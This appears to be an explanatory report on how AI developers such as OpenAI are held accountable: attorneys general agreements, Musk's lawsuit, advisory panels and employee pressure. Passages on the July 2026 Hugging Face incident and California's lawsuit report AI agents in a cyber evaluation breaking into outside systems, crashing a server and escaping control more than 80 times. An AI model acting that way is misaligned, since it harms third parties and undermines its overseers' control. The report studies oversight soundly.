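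In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees offered a court brief objecting to the company's turn towards profit. They offered it in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, had already brought over the same change. Such "friend of the court" briefs let people who aren't parties to a case give the judge information or arguments. The people who file them don't need standing because they ask for no remedy of their own. The former employees argued that the nonprofit's control was central to the mission and that OpenAI had used that control to recruit staff, some of whom would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

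Later that month a larger group sent the two attorneys general a letter titled "Not For Private Gain". The group included former employees, law professors, civil society groups and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate. They asked the officials to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. Writing to the attorneys general made sense because both could sue OpenAI, which hardly any of the signatories could have done themselves.

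On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It would still create a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it.

### Did the campaign cause the reversal?

The reversal came about two weeks after the letter, but the letter didn't prompt the Delaware review. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings opened the review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of OpenAI's plans, six months before the letter and before OpenAI published the plan in full. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser.

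OpenAI said at the time that it had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. It thus credited both kinds of pressure, but "civic leaders" is vague. They may have been the campaigners, or people who had spoken to the commission that OpenAI had recently set up to advise its nonprofit. OpenAI also had a reason to credit them, since listening to civic leaders makes a company look better than fearing a lawsuit does.

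The officials give a narrower account. The Delaware announcement attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta and does not mention the campaign. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, Bonta describes a "robust investigation" of about a year and a half and extensive negotiations in which his office secured concessions. Elected officials like to take credit, but their account better fits who had power over the restructuring. Either attorney general could have gone to court to block it or delayed it for years, and OpenAI's investors wanted it finished.

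The attorneys general were therefore probably the main cause, though the campaign may have influenced them. It gave them a worked-out legal argument, evidence from former staff about what nonprofit control had meant inside the company, and some assurance that the public would support them in opposing a large local employer. Notes from the two offices could show whether any of this changed their position. Musk's suit was also heading to trial, which gave OpenAI a reason to want a structure it could defend to a jury.

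The campaigners did not get everything they wanted. The restructuring went ahead and abolished the limit on how much investors could earn. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the Not For Private Gain coalition called the result contrary to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan. The campaigners' victory was to preserve the control that the nonprofit already had before December 2024.

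### The terms of October 2025

The negotiations continued for almost six months after the reversal. In early September, both attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) reports that they considered safe deployment "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and said their offices would enforce it. This was an ambitious reading of charity law because it treated the safety of a product as part of the charity's purpose. Attorneys general mostly use charity law to stop people from misspending charitable money.

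The final terms reflect that view. California set them out in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the state's Department of Justice and OpenAI signed in late October. Delaware made similar commitments a condition of its decision not to object. Four of them bear most directly on safety decisions:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it | The nonprofit, under a contract with the company; California, in court |
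| Priority of the mission | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | The nonprofit, by removing directors; possibly shareholders; California, in court |
| Notice | Advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice of a change of control or mission | California, in court |
| Information | Regular meetings with the attorney general and a public report at least once a year | California, in court |

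The committee's power is the strongest of these on paper, because the committee can stop a model that has passed every test in the Preparedness Framework. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. According to the memorandum, the committee already had this power under a board resolution of September 2024. The attorneys general obtained a promise that OpenAI would not quietly take it away.

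The duty to put the mission first is stricter than what Delaware law normally requires. Suppose a month's delay to a release would cost OpenAI $500 million. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that sum against the danger to hospitals, but OpenAI's directors have to ignore it. This is hard to enforce because nobody can see what a director is really thinking. A director worried about the $500 million can still defend an early release in terms of the mission, by arguing that it would give defenders better tools or that rivals would otherwise set the pace. OpenAI has itself suggested, as the Los Angeles Times notes, that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe.

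It is also uncertain which shareholders could enforce this duty, because Section 367 sets an ownership threshold for suits over the normal duty to balance interests, and this duty forbids balancing. Even if shareholders could sue, most would have little reason to object that directors gave too much weight to shareholders' financial interests. The OpenAI Foundation is the obvious exception. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put its stake at about 26%, far above any threshold, and the Foundation can remove the company's directors without going to court. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would mostly be enforcing the duty against themselves.

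That leaves the attorneys general. Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI has consented to that court's authority. The right to notice comes with no veto. If the nonprofit decided to give up the special shares through which it controls the company, a decision the memorandum leaves to its board, Bonta would have 21 days to examine the change. He could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but to stop the change he would have to persuade a judge. Delaware's announcement lists the commitments without naming a procedure for enforcing them, so Jennings would presumably rely on her general authority over charities.

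The memorandum doesn't give campaigners, employees or users a right to enforce it. They can report a breach to the attorney general, but he doesn't have to explain why he did or didn't act.

### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Musk's suit tested whether a private person could do what the attorneys general had not. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and claimed that its leaders had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to remove Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, undo the restructuring, and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm. These demands went well beyond what the two states had asked for.

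Musk lost his suit against OpenAI in May 2026 because he had filed it too late. The law allowed three years for the charitable trust claim and two for the unjust enrichment claim, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk had filed in federal court in August 2024, so the trust claim could not rest on harm from before August 2021. He argued that he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known of the conduct as early as 2021. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow the jury's advisory verdict, but she adopted it and dismissed his claims.

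The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or which donors may sue a charity that does. Musk, a founding donor, did get his claims to a three-week trial, which is more than a user or a hospital could expect. But few stakeholders have given a developer $38 million, and the outcome shows that even those who have must act while the change is under way. Musk also owned a competing AI company, which OpenAI's lawyers emphasized. Their point had some force, because a private plaintiff chooses his own reasons for suing, and the public benefits only if those reasons coincide with the mission. Musk said he would appeal.

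Although the plaintiff lost, the suit required Kolter to testify, and his testimony is the best public record of how the Safety and Security Committee uses its powers. That record came from the suit, not from anything OpenAI had to publish under its agreements with the states.

### Has anyone used the terms?

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviews OpenAI's first ten months under the agreements and quotes Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. On many other occasions, the committee had delayed a release by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no resistance from the company.

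This is evidence that a board committee has changed safety decisions. It is less clear how much credit the attorneys general deserve, because the committee had the same power before October 2025 and the coalition found no details about when or why the committee had asked for the delays. The delays may have reflected serious disputes or lasted only days. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. The executives may have accepted the committee's judgement, or the committee may have asked only for things they didn't mind giving.

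The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a harder test of the committee's oversight. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious agent activity to the cyber evaluation and decided they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

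The committee may lack the means to follow such events. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so one shouldn't read too much into his answer. Still, the description is odd, because the nonprofit's main legal function is to supervise the company.

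Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of the commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with another eight, often for lack of evidence either way. It considered three potentially broken, including the duty to put the mission first. The coalition is not neutral, since it campaigned against the restructuring, but its list shows how little an outsider can check. The contract that gives the committee its right of approval is secret, as is the content of the meetings with the attorneys general. OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security", so outsiders don't know which decisions the two strongest terms cover. The first annual report might have answered some of these questions, but OpenAI had not published it as of September.

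One term of the memorandum did produce a visible change. It required the nonprofit to have a second director, besides Kolter, who does not serve on the company's board. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the agreement's first year, points out that OpenAI made the appointment about six weeks before the deadline and shortly after the Hugging Face incident, and calls it the bare minimum. OpenAI had to appoint someone to meet the requirement, but the incident may well have influenced its choice of a prominent critic of fast AI development. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still serve on both boards.

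The terms appear not to have changed in 2026. The coalition knew of no amendment to the company's charter since the restructuring, and of no step that would have required 21 days' notice. A stock market listing could be the first occasion for a change, since OpenAI would have to show that the nonprofit's special shares and the committee's contract would survive the listing.

### California goes to court

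Bonta responded to the break-in without relying on the memorandum's procedures. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that he had served the subpoena on 29 September as part of a formal investigation. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had the tests under control. He also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the memorandum looks weak too. OpenAI had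 promised to keep his office informed about its operations and make senior staff available to it every quarter, yet a year later he told a judge that he couldn't find out what had happened.

One of the two laws on the complaint's first page forbids unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other deals with public nuisances, which are activities that endanger or obstruct the public, such as a factory poisoning a river. Neither is a charity law, so California could use both against a developer with no public mission. They also suit people such as the hospital's managers fairly well. Bonta argues that organisations that rely on connected computers should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The hospital could not make that argument as a beneficiary of OpenAI's mission or under section 365.

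Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Some of that is true, and a court may decide that the new safeguards are enough. An order would give the state a direct say in how OpenAI tests its models, backed by penalties, which the 2025 agreements did not do.

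The hospital would have no control over any of this. Bonta can settle the suit on terms he considers adequate, as he did with the restructuring. The memorandum remains in force until both parties agree in writing to end it, so a later attorney general could release OpenAI from its promises without consulting the people those promises were meant to protect.

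## What do advisory bodies change?

An attorney general can sue OpenAI on the public's behalf but has no duty to ask the hospital about its concerns. OpenAI could ask the hospital directly, for example by inviting the hospital's head of computer security to join an advisory body, a panel that a developer consults and whose advice it may reject. She might then learn more about the next model than almost anyone else outside the company, but OpenAI could still release it the day after hearing her objections.

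### Five choices that decide a panel's weight

Suppose she joins such a panel while the company is preparing to release a model that is good at finding software flaws. She wants hospitals to have two months to repair their systems first. Whether she succeeds depends largely on five features of the panel.

An adviser's independence depends partly on who appoints and pays her. If the company does, it can pick somebody more agreeable next year. Good pay gives her a reason to avoid conflict with the company, but if the work is unpaid, only people with comfortable jobs elsewhere can afford to do it. A company can reduce its control by putting money in a trust and letting others make the appointments, though it still decides whether to add more money. Arnstein placed hand-picked advisers on the "placation" rung of her ladder of citizen participation.

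Timing matters at least as much. A two-month delay may do the company little harm if she hears about the model while engineers are still planning it, but it means breaking promises to customers if she hears the day before the launch.

An adviser also needs to know whether she may publish her advice. If a confidentiality agreement binds her and the company ignores her advice, no journalist or state official will find out. But a company that expects its advisers to publish has a reason to share less information with them.

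Panels also differ in whether the company has to reply to their advice. A duty to reply in public by a fixed date would not give hospitals their two months, but it would make the company answerable, because an executive would have to explain in writing why two months was too long. Finally, panels differ in who can close them. If the company can, it can do so when the advice is most inconvenient.

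### Google closed its council before it met

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders. It was to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. The council could not stop a product, and Google did not promise to follow its advice.

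One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

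The council never gave any advice, although the affair is often cited as a failure of outside advice. Pressure from Google's own staff led the company to reverse a decision about the council itself. The dispute was about appointments. Google's defenders could argue that a panel drawn from one side of American politics would have little credibility with the other. The petitioners thought that a company should not seek ethical advice from someone who opposed the rights of people its products affect. Google had chosen the members without giving its staff or the public a say, so the argument began only after the names were announced. Google alone could close the council, and when it did, the six members who had neither withdrawn nor been the subject of a petition lost their seats too.

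### Axon's board stopped one product and lost the argument over another

Axon sells Taser stun guns and body cameras to police forces. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board whose members included experts in policing, law and technology. Unlike many panels, the board published reports and saw some plans before Axon acted on them.

The first report from Axon's advisory board, in June 2019, concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras. Axon agreed not to sell face matching on its cameras "at this time". The timing suggests that the board influenced Axon, which acted after the advice was published and said it was following it. But San Francisco had banned its own agencies from using face recognition a month earlier, so Axon also had commercial reasons to wait. The board may have persuaded Axon, or it may have given the company a respectable explanation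 for a decision it was already inclined to make. Axon held back for about six years, until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

The second dispute went much worse. In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use drones carrying Tasers only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted eight to four against the trial. On 24 May a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to put Taser drones in schools, which went far beyond the trial the board had just rejected.

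The board published its disagreement. Nine of its twelve members then resigned, writing that before the announcement they had pleaded with the company to pull back. On 5 June Smith said that Axon was pausing the project and that he regretted the resignations.

He therefore knew the members were leaving when he announced the pause, so their departure probably contributed. Wide public criticism of the idea of armed drones in classrooms also put pressure on Axon. The private vote alone had changed nothing. Axon seems to have changed course because people with inside knowledge publicly rejected the plan within days, while it was getting wide attention.

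### Meta's board can give orders, but only about particular posts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built the most elaborate of these bodies. Its Oversight Board began taking cases in October 2020. Users who lose an appeal inside Meta can ask the board to review the decision, but it accepts only a tiny share of requests. If the board rules that a post must come down or go back up, Meta has to comply unless that would break the law. The board may also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly within 60 days but can reject them.

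In January 2023 Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left the video online because it considered it newsworthy. That June Meta's Oversight Board overruled the decision and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video, as the ruling required, but refused to suspend the accounts, since the recommendation was not binding.

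The board's independence depends mainly on how it is funded. Meta put $130 million into a separate trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022, so it cannot immediately cut off the board's funds over a ruling it dislikes, though it can decline to renew them. The trust formally appoints members and may not remove them because of how they voted.

By its own count, the board has made more than 300 recommendations, and Meta has carried out or started work on about three-quarters of them. This is better evidence than most advisory bodies can offer, because anyone can compare the published recommendations with Meta's published replies. But the count gives small and large changes equal weight, and telling users which rule they broke, though useful, is much easier for Meta to accept than suspending a head of government. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States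 and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. Three months later the board complained that Meta had announced these changes hastily and outside its regular procedure.

If an AI developer copied this design, its panel would have binding power only over smaller decisions. The panel could require the developer to have ChatGPT answer a question it had wrongly refused, but could only advise on whether to release the next model. The panel would also rule too late. Meta can restore a post a month late with limited harm, but a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

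### OpenAI's commission asked for what OpenAI had already conceded

In April 2025, while OpenAI still planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, it set up a commission to advise the nonprofit. Lovely reports in *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* that the advisers had 90 days to tell the board how the nonprofit's philanthropy could tackle large social problems, particularly in California. They were Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union; Monica Lozano, a former newspaper executive; Robert Ross, who had run a California health foundation; and Jack Oliver, a lawyer and investor. The convener, Daniel Zingale, had advised governors of both parties, according to OpenAI's *Nonprofit commission advisors*.

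Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) suggested that the commission might have more to do with winning support for the restructuring than with philanthropy. OpenAI needed California's attorney general not to object, and it had chosen people with deep connections in the state but, as Lovely notes, no clear experience in AI governance. Click2Houston's *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers* (2025) reported that nonprofit leaders who wanted the attorney general to step in called the commission "a calculated distraction". They objected that OpenAI had asked it how the nonprofit should spend its money, when the dispute was over whether the nonprofit could give up control of the company.

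OpenAI's advisory board wanted the nonprofit to stay in control. *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (Huerta, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) calls for a firm commitment to independence, safety and accountability, and credits hundreds of organisers, technologists and others for contributing to the report. The board considered AI "too consequential" for a corporation to govern alone, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*. Value The Markets' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* adds that the board imagined a nonprofit with a broad mandate to help everyone take part in developing AI.

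The advisers were therefore more independent than the critics feared. But the report came out on 17 July, more than two months after OpenAI had agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, so it cannot have caused that decision. The advisers may have argued for it privately in April.

The report had a more visible effect on the work OpenAI had asked about. The next day, the company announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organisations, which it later named the People-First AI Fund. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) described how the Foundation was beginning to use the much larger resources it gained from the restructuring. Grants to community groups may do plenty of good, but they don't give those groups any part in deciding whether a model is safe to release.

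### The well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI announced eight members of an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry a month earlier (Ammon News, *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry*). In August, the parents of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT had sued the company.

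According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". This is fair to the advisers, who shouldn't be blamed for a product they don't control, but it also leaves OpenAI free to ignore them. OpenAI did not commit to replying to their advice or letting them publish it, and it did not mention pay or terms of office. By June 2026 its page listed six members, including Ross from the nonprofit commission. The page no longer listed anyone from Stanford or Oxford, which Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* had named at the launch, and it gave no reason.

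The council's clearest effect is on parental controls, which let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT. Before the council was formally created, OpenAI consulted some of its future members about which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a child might be in distress. OpenAI says their feedback shaped the tone of the messages to parents. The only evidence for this is the company's own account, but the claim is specific and modest enough to believe. The advisers seem to have improved controls that OpenAI was already building under legal and public pressure.

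Adult mode was a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for users whose age OpenAI had verified. Sam Altman announced it the same day the company introduced the council, with a launch due in December. The council's members had met OpenAI's staff in person the week before. In its account of their early discussions, OpenAI mentions the meaning of well-being but not erotica.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the council had unanimously opposed the plan at a meeting in January. Members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get past the age checks. One reportedly warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming a strong attachment to ChatGPT. If the report is right, the council's advice was clear, but OpenAI sought it at least three months after publicly promising the product.

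By then OpenAI had missed the December date and was aiming for the first quarter of 2026. It kept the plan after the January meeting, postponed the launch again in early March and then shelved it indefinitely, as the Financial Times reported later that month. The advisers got the outcome they wanted, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to it. OpenAI said it delayed the launch in March because other work had priority and it needed more time to get the product right. The Financial Times also described unease among staff and investors, and the company's system for estimating ages was still mistaking some minors for adults. A senior safety executive had also opposed the release. OpenAI fired her, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different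 employees this week*.

The advisers' unanimous objection did not stop the plan when they raised it, but it may have helped to stop the plan two months later. The public record does not support a stronger conclusion.

### A council without a public mandate

OpenAI also had a Mission Advisory Council as of October 2026. The council came to public notice that month when Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, addressed a letter to it, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told all three bodies that "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". As former insiders, they presumably had a reason to include the council, but they did not describe its members or powers.

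In June 2026 OpenAI's *Our structure* described the Foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee at some length but did not mention the council. Perhaps OpenAI created it later, or regards it as an internal matter. OpenAI's research leaders did not mention the council either in their public reply to the letter, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. The council's name suggests that it gives advice rather than orders, but a name is poor evidence of a mandate. The council may be influential inside the company, but the hospital can't reach OpenAI through it because the hospital doesn't know whom to write to or what they are allowed to do.

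| Body | Who appoints and pays | Sees plans before the decision? | May it publish? | Must the company reply? | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Google appointed; pay unclear | It never met | Google planned a summary | No | Google, after nine days |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Sometimes; Axon went beyond the drone plan it had shown the board | Yes, and it did | No known duty, though Axon answered the 2019 report | Axon; most members left first |
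| Meta's Oversight Board | A trust, with Meta's money | Rarely; it mostly reviews past decisions | Yes | Yes, and it must obey rulings on single posts | Meta can stop funding it |
| OpenAI's nonprofit commission | OpenAI appointed; pay unclear | It advised on future spending; its report followed the decision on control | Its report is public | No known duty | It had a 90-day task |
| OpenAI's Expert Council | OpenAI appointed; pay unclear | Yes on parental controls; on adult mode, after the announcement | No stated right | No known duty | Presumably OpenAI |
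| OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### What can advisers do when the company says no?

Advisers can put pressure on a company without resigning, although Axon's board made its strongest impression by leaving. None of the advisers here could dismiss an executive or block a product, but Meta's board can overrule the company on a post and make it explain a refusal. Making objections public can also hurt a company. Axon's board had publicly attacked the school drones before most of its members left. The objections to adult mode reached the press while the council still existed, though it isn't known who disclosed them.

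Resignation also hurts the advisers' own cause. Each adviser can use it only once, and it works best for people the public recognises. As Hirschman's warning suggests, the members who care most about a plan are likely to leave first. When the nine left, Axon lost most of the outsiders who could see its plans early and were willing to vote against them. Axon later formed a new advisory council, just as it had formed the previous body. A threat to resign might achieve more than a resignation, if executives believe it and still have time to change the plan. Such threats usually stay private, so the public record probably understates them.

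Another criticism is that panels lend credibility to decisions already made. This fits some of the facts about OpenAI well. The company recruited respected Californians while it needed California's consent, and introduced experts on well-being on the day it promised erotica. The criticism fits Axon's 2019 report poorly, because in that case the company gave up, for years, a product that police forces might have bought. It also doesn't fully fit OpenAI's commission, whose members used their report to defend the control that OpenAI had tried to end.

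A panel that a company appoints to help its reputation can therefore harm it. Axon would have had less bad press in June 2022 if it had never had an ethics board, because criticism of its drones from nine outsiders would have made less news than criticism from nine of its own advisers. A company that learns from this will choose advisers who are less likely to criticise it publicly, or deny the panel the right to publish.

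## When does pressure from employees change a decision?

A company may be unable to finish its next model if ninety researchers resign, whereas the resignation of nine advisers would mainly embarrass it. Employees can also object while executives are still deciding, which most other stakeholders cannot do.

Suppose one of the company's researchers wants hospitals to have the two months the security adviser asked for, but she has no vote. Even Anthropic's Class E shares give employees a say only on a short list of special subjects. Her influence depends on how much the company would lose if she and her colleagues stopped cooperating.

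### Why executives listen to people they can dismiss

Pressure from employees is more likely to change a decision when those employees are expensive to replace. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that the best researchers are in extremely short supply and that bidding for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies also fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make hiring harder.

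A company can usually survive one person leaving, but several people leaving together is much more dangerous, because the people who train a model together know things about it that no newcomer could learn in a few weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November 2026 blog post, gives the example of a dozen top researchers threatening to walk out. Their employer would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it. Many of the researchers would also go to a competitor if they left.

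Employees know about problems that outsiders can't see. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report on models that no customer had used. The public also has some reason to believe employees who criticise their employer, because those employees usually risk losing money.

### What weakens their position

Being paid in shares discourages employees from speaking up. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that become theirs only after a set period, so leaving early can mean giving up a lot of money. Employees who already own shares lose money if a delayed release lowers the company's value. A stock market listing may make leaving easier, because former employees could then sell their shares.

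Immigration law makes protesting riskier for some employees. An engineer on an H-1B visa, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A famous researcher could find a new sponsor quickly, but a less prominent colleague might sign a letter anonymously or not at all.

Executives can also answer that a rival will release the same thing anyway. Many employees believe this, so the argument weakens both their demands and the company's response. The companies could agree to slow down together, but they fear that such an agreement would break competition law, according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times in September 2026.

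Astral Codex Ten suggests that employees of rival AI developers could agree on safety limits in place of the companies. Suppose OpenAI wanted to adopt a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic would otherwise do so first. Staff at both companies could threaten to strike if either adopted it, and neither company would then need to fear that the other would go first. Negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies, although the post concedes that this example may be borderline legal. The strike threat also would not stop Meta or a Chinese developer from adopting the design.

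To change a decision, employees would first have to agree with each other. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that Mills found some insiders who think the problems are fixable and others who want training to stop. A company can win over the first group with better safeguards and leave the second too small to threaten it.

### Google gave up Project Maven

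In 2017, Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Most employees found out in early 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Andrias reports in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that employees also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss how to protest. Around a dozen resigned.

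On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Pichai published AI principles a week later. They ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work.

The evidence that employees caused this decision is unusually good. Greene reportedly told the meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company, and the people at the meeting were responsible for much of that backlash. Google also had no obvious commercial reason to stop, since it had been looking for more military business. But it gave up fairly little. Press reports put the contract at about $9 million initially, though leaked emails showed that some managers expected it to grow a great deal. Google also completed the contract instead of cancelling it, and the data company Palantir then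 took over the work, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

In February 2025, less than seven years after making its weapons pledge, Google removed the list of applications it had promised not to pursue. Lovely recounts that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, denied that this was a compromise for the sake of building more advanced AI and pointed to "geopolitical uncertainties". Whether or not he meant it, employees had no say in the change, because Google had written the policy they won and could rewrite it.

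Employees tried again in early 2026, when nearly 1,000 people at Google and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter against the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. The signatories thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). In April, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Google still signed a classified agreement, which according to Lovely permits "any lawful use".

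Refusing would have hurt Google much more in 2026 than in 2018. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others made similar deals. When Anthropic refused to sign without guarantees on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration labelled it a supply chain risk, a designation the government had previously kept for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Google had also shown that it would dismiss protesters when it fired about 50 employees in 2024 over protests against a contract with Israel. In May 2026 staff at Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionise, partly because of the Pentagon deal. A union may give them a more durable way to object, but the vote came too late to affect that deal.

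### OpenAI's staff overruled its board

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees defeated the nonprofit's board, the only body with the legal power to overrule the chief executive. The board had dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave staff and the public no examples of what he had done.

By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest. Employees then published a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. One was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only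 Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

The threat to leave was so effective because employees had little to lose by carrying it out. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. The board appointed two replacement chief executives in three days, but it couldn't replace nine-tenths of the company. The board also wouldn't have made AI development much safer by holding out, because the same people would have done similar work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them.

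Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and he had begun negotiating before the letter appeared. But the directors had resisted that pressure all weekend, and they agreed to reinstate him less than two days after the letter. The staff were therefore probably decisive, though only because Microsoft had made their threat to quit believable.

The OpenAI employees who demanded Sam Altman's return had mixed motives. Many trusted him, or resented the board for not explaining why it had fired him. The crisis also threatened a pending deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have let many of them sell shares. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a 2024 interview that employees had been led to believe the company would collapse unless Altman came back, and that some were afraid to oppose him.

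It is also debatable whether the dispute was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Still, the episode showed that a board with a safety mandate could not remove a chief executive the staff wanted to keep. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, had publicly called on the board to resign during the dispute. Six months later he left the company, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

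### What the 2026 letter asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of several rival developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They worried that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say when anyone should use those tools to slow development.

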